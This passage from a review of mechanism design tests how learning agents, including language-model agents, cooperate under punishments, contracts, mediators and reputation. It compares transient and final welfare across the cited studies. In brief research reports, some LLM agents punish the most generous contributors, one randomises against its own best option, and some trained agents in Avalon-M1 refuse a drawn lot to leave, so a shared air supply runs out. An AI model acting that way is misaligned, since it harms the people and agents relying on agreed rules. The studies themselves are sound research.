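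Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, compared these two values of k. Four groups of five students played about 25 paid rounds at each value, and half of the groups started with the low value. Players chose their equilibrium request 38% of the time when k was 1 and 80% of the time when it was 100. Average efficiency rose from 91.1% to 97.7%. Welfare improved much less than individual behaviour did, partly because several wrong requests can still add up to nearly the right quantity.

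A higher k does not always speed up learning. In *Individual evolutionary learning with many agents*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2012) simulated groups of five agents with a range of values for k. Each agent keeps a collection of possible requests, scores them by what they would have earned in the last round, copies the better ones and occasionally adds a variation. The table gives the average number of rounds, over 1,000 runs for each k, before every agent's request first came within 0.1 of its equilibrium value.

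| Punishment parameter k | 10 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 180 | 260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to equilibrium | 26.1 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 14.8 | 40.0 | 72.8 |

When k is low, agents overreact to each other and need time to average out the swings. When k is very high, they rush to match one another and often agree on the wrong request. An agent that then tries a request closer to equilibrium pays a penalty for differing from the others, so it drops the attempt. The group has to wait until the right combination of changes happens by chance.

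*A behavioral model for mechanism design* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2011) reports experiments with people at the California Institute of Technology that were consistent with the U-shaped curve. The human players were slightly faster than the simulated ones, but less stable and slightly less efficient. The usual theory gives only thresholds. For these valuations, best responses are sure to converge once k exceeds 30, and the game becomes supermodular above 80. We can't tell from these thresholds that learning was fastest at 50 among the simulated values, or that raising k far beyond 80 would slow it.

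Slow convergence need not mean a large transient loss. In the simulated economy, the surplus is highest, at 525, when the agents produce 5 units, and it falls by 21 times the square of any deviation from that quantity. If all five agents settle temporarily on a request of 0.8 instead of 1, they produce 4 units and lose only 4% of the surplus. If they settle on 2, they produce 10 units and lose all of it. A high k can leave a group stuck at either request for dozens of rounds. The number of rounds doesn't show which, so a full comparison would need the surplus in every round.

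More experimentation shortened the wait, up to a point. With k at 260, groups took an average of 223 rounds when agents replaced 0.33% of their stored requests each round, and 42 rounds when they replaced 10%. This experimentation reduces earnings unusually little, because agents test new requests against the previous round's results before using them. Learners that have to try a request to find out what it earns would bear the losses from bad requests.

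The best value of k also depends on the number of players. Arifovic and Ledyard repeated the simulations with 50 and 100 agents, keeping the cost of the good per person constant. If k grew in proportion to the group, convergence took only a few rounds longer at most values, so the fastest value for 100 agents was 1,000. A designer who tested k = 50 on five people and then used it for a hundred would be applying a penalty a twentieth as strong as the one that worked best in the simulations.

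Another reason to avoid very low values of k is that learners can get stuck at an inefficient equilibrium. The laboratory economies have a single equilibrium, but Page and Tassier (2007) proved that in a large class of other economies the Groves–Ledyard formula has many inefficient equilibria that are stable. These equilibria can disappear when k is large or when the rules restrict which requests players may send. In such an economy, a designer might accept slower learning from a high k to rule out a permanent loss of welfare.

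## Simulations with learning and evolving agents

Two mechanisms can lead to the same outcome at equilibrium but differ greatly in how long agents take to reach it and how much they pay before they do. Simulations can separate the equilibrium outcome from the process of reaching it, because the experimenter can run the same learners under each mechanism. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) makes this comparison with a buyer and a seller. The traders settled after about 200 iterations under the paper's own mechanism. Under an earlier mechanism aimed at the same trade, they typically needed 2,500 or more, paid far more in transfers and gained less from trading while they learned.

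### One trade under three sets of rules

The seller's cost is either 2 or 8, and the buyer's value is either 12 or 20. The designer wants them to trade one unit, at a price of 6 if the cost is 2 and the value is 12, and at a price of 10 otherwise. In the simulations the cost is 8 and the value is 12, so the price should be 10 and each trader should gain 2.

The designer doesn't know the cost or the value, so each trader reports both numbers twice. The designer uses one report to set the trade and checks it against what the seller says about the cost and the buyer says about the value in the other. Suppose the buyer claims that the cost is 2, hoping for the lower price. The seller would lose 2 on that trade. The seller can challenge the claim by stating the true cost, and the rules then substitute a trade of half a unit for a total of 3, on which the seller loses only 1. A seller whose cost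 really was 2 would earn 4 from the claimed trade and only 2 from the substitute, so they would have no reason to challenge a true claim.

A trader pays a fine if the other trader challenges their report. The proof requires this fine to be more than twice the largest difference that the choice of trade can make to anyone's payoff. That difference is at least 4 here, so each fine exceeds 8, while the correct trade creates a total gain of only 4. Like scheme A, the mechanism relies on a threat that costs nothing at equilibrium, when the intended trade takes place and nobody challenges a report.

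The simulated traders learn by regret matching, a rule that the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed in 2000. For each message m it could send, a trader calculates

R(m) = average over past rounds of (what m would have earned − what the trader did earn),

with the other trader's messages unchanged. It then sends m in the next round with probability

max(R(m), 0) / (sum of all positive regrets).

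If three messages have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the trader sends them with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. The trader needs to know what each message would have earned, but not what the other trader wants.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that a version of this rule leads play towards correlated equilibria, which are distributions over combinations of messages such that no player, when told which message to send, would gain by sending another. That version uses a finer measure of regret, based on what a player would have earned by replacing one particular message with another every time it came up. The simpler formula above, which Banerjee and colleagues give, guarantees only the coarse correlated equilibria described earlier.

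Every ordinary equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but a game may have other correlated equilibria, and learners can end up in those. Banerjee and colleagues proved that every correlated equilibrium of their mechanism gives the intended trade without fines. The slower mechanism's guarantee covers only ordinary equilibria. They also tested a variant of the slower mechanism that occasionally replaces the trade with a lottery, whether or not anyone has lied. This variant took about 5,000 iterations, and its transfers outweighed the gains from trade. The transfers continue indefinitely because the lotteries do.

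As with the tax formulas, part of the early loss depends on whose welfare is counted, because the fines the two traders pay may benefit someone else. The rest is a real loss. When a challenge cuts the trade to half a unit, the total gain falls from 4 to 2, and nobody receives the difference. The slower mechanism can never make up its larger loss, since both mechanisms are designed to produce the same trade and it has no advantage at equilibrium. The evidence for the size of that loss is thin, however, as it comes from sample runs with one combination of cost and value, in which both traders started by sending random messages.

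### Learning to enforce before learning to comply

Reinforcement learners have less information than these traders. They see the reward from the action they took, and usually have to try another action to learn its reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such learners adapt to one another at the same time.

The agents in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* had to learn how to aim a punishment. Groups of eight, drawn from 12 learners, gathered berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 types of berry was poisonous, and an agent that ate it began to earn only 1 point per berry 100 steps later. Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because too much happened between eating it and earning less. Under a taboo, eating the poisonous berry gave an agent a mark that the others could see.

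An agent that punished another lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points, so the group lost 20 in total. If the target was unmarked, the group lost 55. Since poison took 3 points off each later berry, punishing a marked agent raised the group's total only if it prevented a poisoning that would have spoiled at least seven berries.

Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked targets, which quickly raised the group's return. They then became better at hitting marked ones, and started to avoid the taboo berries only once punishment had become reliable. This order follows from the incentives, because an agent that can't trace the effects of the poison has no reason to comply until the others can enforce the rule.

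The extra taboo described earlier was against a harmless berry. The collective return, which includes losses from punishment, was significantly higher with the extra taboo in the third and fourth tenths of training. Differences in the other tenths were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Comparing only final returns would therefore have suggested that the extra taboo made no difference.

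The gain came from fewer poisonings and fewer misdirected punishments. With only one taboo, some populations went back to punishing unmarked agents after they had learned not to. The extra taboo tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, either because there were more types of berry or because the poison took longer to act, though the pattern was uneven.

### Who should punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment, punishment by outsiders and a combination of the two, each with and without a choice of partners. They ran each arrangement 20 times. All agents could see one another's reputations. An agent's reputation rose by 1 for cooperating and 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and 3 for punishing a cooperator.

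| Mechanism | Cooperation at the end | Group reward early on | Group reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct punishment | Lowest | Falls at first | Second highest |
| Direct, with partner choice | Slightly higher | Falls at first | Highest |
| Outsider punishment | Higher | Highest until episode 412 | Below direct punishment |
| Both kinds | Highest, reached soonest | Lowest | Lowest |

A designer who ranked these mechanisms by cooperation would choose the combination, even though it produced the lowest reward throughout. Its agents had two opportunities to punish after every interaction, and they never stopped punishing cooperators. Each mistaken punishment reduced the group's reward by 13 units.

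The early losses under direct punishment may have contributed to its good final result. Defection stayed common for hundreds of episodes, so agents had many chances to learn that punishing defectors benefited them and punishing cooperators did not. By the end, they punished almost only defectors. Under outsider punishment, cooperation spread so quickly that agents may have seen too few defectors to learn whom to punish, as Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest. If so, a designer who shortened the early period of defection might also have lowered the welfare that followed.

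If the group had to fund the bonus for punishing defectors, described earlier, the early loss under direct punishment would be larger, especially after about episode 140, when agents began to punish defectors in large numbers. At the end, direct punishment would still lose the least welfare to punishment, because it led to the least punishment, but its lower level of cooperation would reduce welfare.

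Reputation without punishment did not produce cooperation. Agents who could use reputations to choose partners learned to pick cooperators almost every time. Partner choice slightly improved the best mechanism but did not eliminate its early losses.

### Punishing less when punishment fails

A bonus for punishers can also distort what agents learn. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested a method that gives such a bonus in a game where two agents collect coins. The agents ended up punishing every action to get the bonus and never learned to collect the coins.

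Their alternative pays no bonus and tries to avoid wasted punishment. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. It treats the more harmful actions as defections and punishes them in proportion to the predicted harm. It also keeps track of whether punishment works. The probability of punishing a defection starts at 1 and then becomes

1 − (past periods in which punishment failed) / (all past periods).

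Punishment counts as a failure if defection did not fall from the previous period or stayed close to its long-run average, unless defection was already near zero. An agent whose punishment has failed in six of eight periods punishes the next defection with a probability of 25%. Agents using this rule gradually stopped punishing a program that always defected. Agents without the rule kept punishing it, which lowered their own payoffs and had no effect on the program.

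The agents learn from their rewards minus what they lose by punishing and by being punished. Tang and colleagues report the "collective environment reward", which leaves out both losses. In the coin game, an agent that takes the other agent's coin gains 1 point and the other agent loses 2, so the reported total falls by 1. A full-strength punishment then takes 1.1 points from each agent. Welfare falls by 3.2 in all, but the reported total still falls by only 1.

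This omission hides the benefit the adaptive rule should bring. When Tang and colleagues fixed the probability of punishing at 1, the average reward in the coin game was 24.617, compared with 24.628 under the adaptive rule, and the results in three other games were just as close. They attribute this to agents learning to avoid punishment, which left the rule with little effect. But the reported reward would have been much the same even if the rule had saved a great deal on punishment.

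Their public goods experiments show that a sanction strong enough in theory may be too weak for learners. Five agents each had one unit to contribute, and they should have had an incentive to contribute it once each punisher took more than 0.1 from a free-rider, regardless of the punisher's own cost. In the simulations, a penalty of 0.2 produced full cooperation only if punishing cost 0.4 or less, while a penalty of 0.3 produced it at every cost tested, up to 1.4. Tang and colleagues suggest that a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn when the penalty is weak.

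### When strategies spread through a population

Evolutionary models replace the individual learner with a population. Under replicator dynamics, if a share x of the population uses a strategy, that share changes at the rate

x × (the strategy's payoff − the population's average payoff).

The four-player public goods game shows what this implies for the transient. Let y be the share of free-riders in a large population, let each free-rider lose s tokens to sanctions, and spread the cost of punishing evenly over everyone. Free-riding saves 12 tokens, so y changes at the rate

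−(s − 12) × y × (1 − y).

Contributors spread slowly while they are rare, because few players earn the higher payoff. Starting from 90% free-riders instead of 50% makes the total transient loss 3.3 times as large.

In this model, a harsher sanction automatically speeds up learning. With scheme A's costs and half the population free-riding at first, a sanction of 15 tokens produces a transient loss of about 30 tokens per group, with time measured in the model's own units. A sanction of 30 tokens reduces the loss to 8. In the earlier example, where free-riding shrank by a fixed 10% a round, the same doubling increased the loss. The payoffs are the same in both calculations, so whether the harsher sanction is better depends on how agents are assumed to learn.

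Replicator dynamics have no randomness. Han and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues use finite populations in which one agent at a time compares itself with another and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × the other agent's payoff advantage)).

The parameter β measures how closely imitation follows payoffs. At β = 0.1, an agent has only a 57% chance of copying someone who earns 3 units more, and it sometimes copies agents who earn less. In the model of Han and colleagues, agents also occasionally switch strategy at random, so the population never settles permanently. Han and colleagues calculate the share of time the population spends in each possible mix of strategies, then use those shares to compute average welfare.

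Peer punishment usually produced more cooperation than peer reward but less welfare. Welfare usually fell when punishment took more from the target per unit spent, and generally rose when rewards gave the recipient more per unit spent. Much of this follows from how payoffs add up. A reward that takes 1 unit from the giver and gives the recipient, say, 3 raises total welfare by 2 units each time an agent uses it. Two agents who reward each other therefore each gain 2 units on top of what they earn from cooperating.

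### More cooperation, less welfare

An institution that pays for rewards faces a different problem when some of the money is lost before it reaches the cooperators. Suppose that 70% of the spending reaches them, in a population of 100 where cooperating costs an agent 1 unit and gives another agent 2, with β = 0.1. If agents very rarely switch strategies at random, nearly everyone cooperates or nearly everyone defects at any given time, and a formula from Nguyen and colleagues gives the share of time spent cooperating. The table below combines this formula with the payoffs and the institution's spending to give welfare per agent, which would be 1 under full cooperation without an institution.

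| Reward received by each cooperator | Time spent cooperating | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1.25 | 91% | 0.42 |
| 1.50 | 99% | 0.35 |
| 2.00 | over 99.9% | 0.14 |

A reward of 1.02 just cancels the gain from defecting. Raising it to 1.25 is worthwhile because cooperation becomes much more common. Above 1.25, the institution pays every cooperator more but gets little extra cooperation. Han and colleagues found the same kind of peak in simulations with an equally wasteful reward, although theirs came when only about half of the population was cooperating.

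This gap between cooperation and welfare is separate from the gap between early and late welfare. Han and colleagues' averages describe a population that has been running indefinitely, so how it first reached cooperation does not affect them. A mechanism could do well on that average and still produce very low welfare in the first hundred rounds.

The score used by Nguyen and colleagues covers only the transition. It depends on how long the population stays mixed, so even a pure transfer has a single best size. This dependence doesn't distort their comparison of reward and punishment, because incentives that change the payoff gap by the same amount move the population through the same mixes at the same speed. Under their condition, in a population of 100, a reward scheme scores higher in this comparison than punishment of any efficiency if at least 54% of the spending reaches cooperators.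 The scheme in the table easily meets this condition.

After the transition, the ranking depends on whether the population ends up cooperating or defecting. If everyone cooperates, nobody is penalized and welfare is 1, while an equally strong reward of 1.25 has to be paid to everyone and leaves welfare at 0.46. Punishment therefore overtakes reward, as threats did in the earlier comparison of fines and bonuses. If everyone defects, everyone is penalized in every round, and the reward costs nothing because nobody earns it. That may be why Han and colleagues found that institutional rewards yielded positive welfare over a much wider range of settings than penalties did.

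### What the training curves leave open

We can't tell from these simulations how long a transient would last in use. If two traders met once a day, 2,500 iterations would take almost seven years, while trading programs might finish them in seconds. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents played ten rounds in each episode, so outsider punishment kept its lead for more than 4,000 rounds. People in the Melbourne experiment recovered their early losses from punishment in about 15 rounds. A break-even horizon counted in training steps therefore does not carry over from simulated learners to real ones, although rankings may.

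The experimenter also chooses how fast the agents learn. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, agents learn where to move on a ring of 64 patches. They crowd around the richest patches and end up worse off than if they had moved at random. Random movement gives a welfare of about 2,199, and the average loss relative to it ranged from 74 to 1,417 across the tested learning rates. A toll on crowding recovered almost all of the loss at one pair of learning rates, raising welfare from 1,599 to 2,193, but at another pair it raised welfare from 781 to only 1,617.

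The ranking can also depend on when training stops. After 200 episodes, welfare was 1,977 when all the agents learned and 1,759 when only the cooperators did. Between episodes 1,400 and 1,600, the ranking was reversed, with averages of 1,587 and 1,731. Language models can change even faster. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), contributions to a public good without punishment averaged 81% of the endowment at training step 100 and 31% at step 150.

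Exploration settings can affect the final scores as well. Dasgupta and Musolesi let the exploration rate fall to 0.01 for playing the game but only to 0.2 for punishing. At 0.2, an agent punishes by accident in about a tenth of its decisions about whether to punish, and agents with both kinds of punishment make twice as many of those decisions. If the reward figures include exploratory moves, this setting explains some of the poor result from combining the two kinds.

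Calculating a transient loss requires data on welfare throughout training, which published results rarely include in usable form. Tang and colleagues plot whole learning curves but tabulate only one number per game for each version of their method. Banerjee and colleagues show the transfers only in graphs of sample runs. Dasgupta and Musolesi give the episode at which outsider punishment lost its lead in reward per episode, but not the size of that lead, so a reader can't calculate when direct punishment caught up in total reward.

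## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model can read a mechanism's rules before its first move, so it may not need 16 sanctions to learn that free-riding no longer benefits it. The same model can also play under a contract, a mediator or a threat without retraining, so an experimenter can change the mechanism while keeping the agents the same. Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of mechanism in this way. They used six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two; the others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

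### Four mechanisms with the same equilibrium payoffs

The six models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. Each game has a single equilibrium, in which everybody defects, although everybody would earn more if they all cooperated. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. The seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense, so both have a reason to undercut each other down to 2.

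Under repetition, the same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Under reputation, players change partners every round and see each new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. A mediator acts for any player who delegates to it, following a public plan that depends on who else has delegated. A contract sets payments between the players based on what each does. The models proposed the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on which to use.

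In the theorem behind the comparison, Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a combination of actions gives every player strictly more than an equilibrium of the original game, then mediation and contracts each have an equilibrium with those higher payoffs. So do repetition and the fuller version of reputation, if another round is likely enough. These equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning that all their threats are credible. For the basic version of reputation, and whenever players see only a limited number of past rounds, as they did in the experiments, the theorem guarantees only an ordinary equilibrium with those payoffs, whose threats need not be credible.

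The proofs use versions of grim trigger. With full records, that rule sustains cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 25% in the traveller's dilemma, 50% in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 62.5% in the trust game. An 80% chance is therefore enough in all four. The mediator in the proof cooperates for everyone if all players delegate. If any player doesn't, it defects for the players who did.

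A contract can make cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that the models played, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Suppose a contract makes each player pay the other 1.5 if the other cooperates. A player facing a cooperator then earns 2 by cooperating, because the two payments cancel, and 1.5 by defecting. A player facing a defector earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

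All of these mechanisms have a bad equilibrium as well as a good one. Universal defection remains an equilibrium because a single player gains nothing by accepting the contract if everyone else is going to reject it and defect.

### A large gap that almost disappears

Tewolde and colleagues put welfare on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). They ran every combination of models three times. In the table below, the number before each arrow is average welfare when all six models are equally common, and the number after it is welfare once the population has adapted. The figures for individual games are the published payoffs converted to the same scale.

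| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.84 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 1.00 | 0.71 → 1.00 | 0.78 → 1.00 | 0.801 → 0.999 |
| Mediation | 0.83 → 1.00 | 0.47 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.695 → 1.000 |
| Repetition | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.99 | 0.36 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.587 → 0.992 |
| None | 0.10 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.072 → 0.021 |

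Contracts start 0.21 ahead of repetition, but after adaptation the lead is only 0.007. That is too small to establish the final order, because the standard error of repetition's final average across the four games is 0.005. The initial order also varies between games. In the trust game, repetition ranks first before adaptation but finishes last by about 0.001.

Adaptation here means users switch models. Tewolde and colleagues took the payoffs from the recorded games and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more than average gain users. The models learned nothing between steps and played no new games. Welfare rose under the mechanisms because the population shifted to models that did well under them. Without a mechanism, the same process lowered welfare because the more cooperative models lost their users.

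This helps explain why contracts lost their lead over mediation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even to the mediator their group had chosen, whereas players almost always accepted the winning contract. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". These two models earned the least under mediation, so they lost users and their mistakes mattered less and less.

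Under repetition, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The score weights each round by the chance of reaching it, so the first three of the 15 rounds played carry about half of the total weight. Defection early in each game therefore already lowers the initial figure of 0.587 considerably.

### What happens between the two scores

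Each adaptation step multiplies a model's share of the population by e^(0.1 × its payoff), then rescales the shares to add up to one. If one model earns a point less than another, its share relative to the other's halves about every 7 steps, but if the difference is 0.01 points, halving takes about 700 steps. Some weaker models may therefore still have had users at step 1,000, which could explain part of repetition's remaining shortfall.

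The payoffs also change over time, because the mix of opponents each model faces changes. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest. Averaged over all runs of that game, it initially earned 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that each player earns under full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially earned 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Contract payments only move points between players, so a model could lose out even when total welfare was high. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts, a problem that usually faded as the occasional defectors lost users.

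They plot these paths only for selected cases, so a reader can't add up the welfare lost under each mechanism. The early gap could still matter a lot, because contracts start 0.106 ahead of mediation and finish only 0.001 behind. If the initial gap lasted ten steps, mediation would need more than 1,000 further steps at its final advantage to catch up in total welfare. If users reconsidered their choice of model once a month, that would take over 80 years.

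The scores also leave out the cost of running mediators and contracts. Enforcing a contract usually requires someone to check what each side did and collect the payments. In the initial population, repetition would become the better choice only if that cost used up about a fifth of the possible gain from cooperation, but in the adapted population 0.7% would be enough.

### Where reputation fails and where it works best

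The basic version of reputation scored 0.321. The fuller version, which has the stronger theoretical guarantee, scored 0.227, perhaps because the models handled its longer records badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. When a partner had just defected, they defected 80–100% of the time. A few defectors could therefore reduce cooperation in many later meetings, because cooperative models defected in response and damaged their own records.

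Reputation has no adapted score because the replicator calculation requires each model's payoff against each fixed set of opponents. Under reputation, the opponents change every round, and earlier meetings affect how everyone plays. So these experiments can't show whether reputation would have caught up as users moved to better models.

The ranking was almost exactly reversed in the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as an additional test. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice if the others cooperate, so full cooperation is already an equilibrium and players only need to coordinate on it. Average welfare, out of a maximum of 5 points, was 4.96 with the basic version of reputation, 4.89 with the fuller version, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediation, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. Contracts did worst among the mechanisms because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged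 only about 3.5 under them, possibly confused by the added rules. After adaptation, average welfare reached 5 even without a mechanism, so a designer willing to wait for users to switch would not need to add any rules in this game.

### Punishment, with and without its costs

That comparison did not include costly punishment. Other experiments have tested it on language models, but most report only contributions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* also reports payoffs, which subtract what agents spent on sanctions and what they lost when others punished them. Groups of seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between an institution that allowed rewards and punishments and one that allowed neither.

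An agent earned 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everybody contributed everything. Rewards moved tokens between agents without changing the group's total, while each punishment token reduced that total by four. Average earnings should therefore equal 40 plus 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, minus losses to punishment. The last column of the table uses this relation to estimate those losses.

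| Model | Contribution | Chose sanctions | Earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 | 3.4 |
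| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 | 10.6 |

Llama contributed five tokens more per round than GPT-4o but earned slightly less. The high-reasoning version of o3-mini contributed well over half of its endowment, yet earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished. The results for this version of o3-mini and for o1-preview each come from a single run, and the other averages come from only five runs each.

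All of the models rewarded more often than they punished, with 0 to 0.88 punishments per reward, compared with 1.66 in the human experiment on which this one was based. GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished, earned the most. The models with stronger reasoning contributed less in these early-2025 tests, but that pattern may no longer hold. Tewolde and colleagues found that, without a mechanism, newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used step-by-step reasoning.

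Punishment can also fail to raise contributions. Teo added the punishment stage from Herrmann and colleagues' experiment to the ten-round public goods game and tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Final-round contributions were lower with punishment at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens per player. In the human data, they were about 12 tokens higher with punishment. The largest drop, 2.32 tokens per player, reduces the group's welfare by 5.6 tokens. Teo's figures do not subtract the cost of punishment, which would reduce welfare further.

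Three of the mid-sized models tended to punish the players who contributed most, while the largest model tended to punish those who contributed least. The models did not appear to be retaliating, since being punished in one round had almost no relation to punishing others in the next. When the software couldn't read an answer, Teo had to treat it as a decision not to punish, so the models probably punished more than the data show.

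*Avalon-M1* gives the opposite result for a larger model, which its developers trained to work in teams on other tasks. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed at 94–97% of the endowment throughout training. Without one, contributions rose from 49% at training step 50 to 81%, fell to 31% as described earlier, and recovered only to 50–53% by the end. The estimated benefit of punishment therefore depends heavily on which version of the model a designer tests.

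These percentages leave out the payoffs lost to punishment, so they can't establish that punishment raised welfare. In the four-player game from the earlier sections, raising contributions from 52% to 95% would add about 21 tokens a round, and five deduction points would almost cancel that gain. If contributions started at 81%, fewer than two points would cancel it. If the threat of punishment was enough to raise contributions and agents rarely used it, most of the gain would remain.

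### Messages before the game

Communication uses few resources and does not itself reduce payoffs. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) first tested it in a four-player stag hunt, where hunting the stag earned each player 10 points if everyone joined in and nothing otherwise, while hunting a hare always earned 3. In groups of four different models, no agent chose the stag without communication. When each agent could send one word before choosing, 96.7% of choices were for the stag. Each game had only three rounds, so at least 90% of first-round choices must have been for the stag, which means there was almost no learning transient.

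The word the agents used most was "stag". Such a message helps in a stag hunt because each player wants to follow through if they expect the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting remains the better choice whatever anyone says, so Tewolde and colleagues exclude non-binding talk from their cooperation mechanisms.

Madmoun and Lahlou then added one-word messages to a ten-round public goods game with punishment, using the same four-player payoffs as earlier. Contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the endowment, but reported earnings, net of the cost of punishment, fell from 184.4 tokens per player to 127.5. They conclude that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

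Another possible explanation, suggested by the reported totals, is that the games with messages and those without had different lengths. When the pool was multiplied by 4 instead of 1.6, groups with messages contributed everything and earned 480.0 tokens per player. Full cooperation in that version pays 80 tokens a round, so 480 is the total for exactly six rounds, not ten. Groups without messages contributed 55% and earned 457.9 tokens per player, more than that rate could have produced in six rounds.

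If the games with messages in the original version also lasted six rounds, players earned about 21.3 tokens a round with messages and 18.4 without. Punishment would have cost each player about 7.3 tokens a round either way, and messages would have raised welfare by raising contributions. If all of the games lasted ten rounds, messages more than doubled the losses from punishment. The published averages don't show how long the games lasted, and a designer choosing between the two rules would need earnings for each round.

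### Why the learning period may be missing

Language models have read about public goods games, or similar ones, before they play. Teo argues that they retrieve a level of cooperation associated with the type of game and then stick to it. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the human data Teo used for comparison, whereas the Qwen models' contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 on average. The largest model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory suggests, but it hardly reacted when told that a particular round was the last.

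Models whose behavior doesn't change have no learning transient, but they may be far from equilibrium. Without punishment, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model contributed 12.47 tokens in the final round, which gives a group of four about 110 tokens, compared with 80 at equilibrium. If it keeps contributing at that level, equilibrium welfare will underestimate actual welfare by about 30 tokens in every round. In the games of Tewolde and colleagues, the models that defected from the start also had no transient, but they were at equilibrium from the first round.

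Prior experience can also make models play worse. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play shorter games first, then gave them written lessons that another model had drawn from the results. In the ten-round public goods game with punishment, these agents earned 153.6 tokens each. Agents with no earlier games earned 211.7, and each agent would have earned 200 if nobody had contributed or punished. Many of the agents given lessons expected betrayal because cooperation had collapsed in the short games. When bland advice replaced the lessons, agents that had played the same sequence of games earned 251.1. Agents can therefore do badly at first under a mechanism because of what they learned elsewhere, even if they understand its rules.

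Some models do change their behaviour during a game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o1-mini's contributions declined to zero over the 15 rounds. The model in *Avalon-M1* opened generously at every stage of its training, but the share of games without punishment in which nobody contributed in the final round was 23% at step 100 and 71% from step 150 onwards. The later versions of the model behaved more like people than Teo's models did.

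Further training can also undermine a mechanism that has worked many times. In another test in *Avalon-M1*, eight agents shared a limited air supply, and two had to leave so that the other six could survive. Some crews drew lots to decide who would leave, but the agents were free to ignore the result. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to training step 190. At step 200, the air ran out in two of the 30 runs because most of the agents drawn refused to leave and nobody else volunteered.

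## Designing and testing mechanisms for the whole learning path

The lottery in *Avalon-M1* would have had a perfect record in any test that stopped at training step 190. A test that starts only once behaviour has settled can miss early losses. A designer can avoid both mistakes by scoring a mechanism on everything that happens while agents learn, and can use the same score to choose which mechanism to use.

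### Training a mechanism against learners

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer and colleagues did this with two nested loops. The mechanism stays fixed in the inner loop while participants learn, and the outer loop improves it:

1. Give the participants random starting strategies.
2. Let them play under the mechanism, and record its return, which is whatever the designer wants to maximise.
3. Let each participant shift its strategy slightly in the direction that raises its own earnings.
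4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, adding up the returns.
5. Adjust the mechanism in the direction that raises this sum, and start again with new participants.

Balaguer and colleagues found the direction in step 5 in one of two ways. They either calculated how a small change in the mechanism would alter the participants' whole course of learning, or tried 256 slightly different versions of the mechanism and moved towards those that did best. Trying versions requires no knowledge of how participants learn, but it took 128 million learning steps (10,000 adjustments, each based on 256 runs of 50 steps).

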